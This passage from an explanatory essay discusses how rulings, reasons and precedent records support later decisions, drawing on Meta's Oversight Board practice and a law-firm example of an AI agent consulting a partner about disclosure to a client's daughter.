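A reason can meet this standard even if it isn't the one behind the person's ruling. Given the daughter's first request and the hint that the partner refused, a model could name any of his three possible grounds. All three would pass, because another reader would infer a refusal from each. Distinguishing the three would require changing the facts, which this check never does.

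A language model's explanation of a person's verdict adds no evidence about that person's reasons, because the model's only information about the person is the verdict. A developer who mixes these explanations with human ones should label which are which. Otherwise a later reader may mistake the model's guess for the partner's own account.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta already has to extend the Board's rulings to other cases. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), every final decision includes a plain-language explanation, and a divided panel may add the dissenters' reasons. Earlier decisions count as precedents and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar.

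The Oversight Board chooses its cases partly for their influence on later ones. Its bylaws (2025) list importance and "precedential impact" as examples of what its selection committee should look for. In a standard decision, the Board examines the case in depth and adds recommendations.

The Oversight Board's summary decisions deal with cases in which Meta reversed itself after the Board asked about them. *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), which concerned an altered picture of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, explains that a panel approves these decisions without public comments and that they "do not have precedential value". They still bind Meta in the case itself, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

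The Board's summary decisions describe Meta's error, so they are more than bare verdicts, but they do not set precedent. American summary affirmances, in contrast, give no reasons but bind lower courts on the exact point decided. The Board evidently considers more than whether a decision includes an explanation. In a summary case, Meta has already conceded, so the panel has not had to test its reasons against an opponent or public comments.

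Meta also has to consider whether it can apply a ruling to what the charter calls "identical content with parallel context". If the Board orders Meta to restore a picture, Meta looks for other copies in similar circumstances. In *Oversight Board cases*, Meta promises to apply the decision to them where this is technically and operationally possible. Software can find identical pictures without the Board's reasons, but someone judging whether the context is parallel must know which circumstances mattered. The Board's reasons help them do this.

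Automatic matching can spread a bad verdict as easily as a good one. In a case from Colombia, Meta had added a cartoon of police officers beating a man to a bank of forbidden images, and its software automatically removed copies. The Oversight Board found that users had appealed 215 of these removals and that 210 of the appeals had succeeded. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case.

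Those appeals served as repeated audits of the original decision. If that decision had been right and reviewers wrongly allowed one appeal in ten, three successes in a row would have had a one in a thousand chance. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, but that cannot explain 210 successes in 215 appeals over the same picture. Meta had these contrary verdicts and did not use them to correct the original decision.

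In *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's removal of a video of violence between communities. A majority also approved removing all identical videos because of "heightened tensions and ongoing violence" in the state. That reason sets a limit that the bare order lacks, so once the violence has ended, a moderator can ask whether a copy in a news report should still come down.

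Recommendations can carry the Board's reasoning further than matching can. They are not binding, but Meta must consider them when it develops its policies and publicly report what it does in response. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta can also request an advisory opinion to clarify an earlier decision. The opinion is not binding, but requesting one is the closest procedure in the charter to putting a twin case to the Board.

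### What to keep in a ruling record

These tests require a record with a little more than a verdict and a reason. The partner's record for the daughter's first request could look like this.

| Entry | What the partner's record contains | Use in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The daughter's message and the client's file, including the request for secrecy | Material for building twins |
| Verdict | Do not tell her about the loan | The answer that a twin may reverse |
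| Stated reason | She has shown no authority to act for the estate | The fact to change first |
| What would have changed the result | Proof of authority, if she also used the portal | A prediction to compare with his next verdict |
| Doubts | Unsure whether the client's wish for secrecy binds an administrator | The next case to ask about |

The facts for a twin case should come from the original documents, not from a summary by the person who ruled. People who have just decided a case tend to mention the facts that support their decision, so the summary may omit the one that mattered. If the partner had left out the client's request, the agent could not have tested whether it affected the ruling.

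The fourth entry can also suggest which facts made no difference. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight does not matter to them. This inference is uncertain, because people may also omit a feature they failed to notice. A direct question can test it, such as whether the partner would have answered a stranger differently.

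It also helps to record who wrote the reason, whether it came before or after the verdict, and the result of any twin test. When several people rule together, the record should include each person's reason. Full records take time, so a developer might ask for them only in a random sample of cases and in cases that fall outside the usual pattern.

The entry for doubts, where a ruler may also write "I don't know why", matters for the daughter's second message. The partner's stated reason suggests that the agent may tell her through the portal now that she is the administrator. But his doubt is about this situation, so the agent should ask him before it replies.
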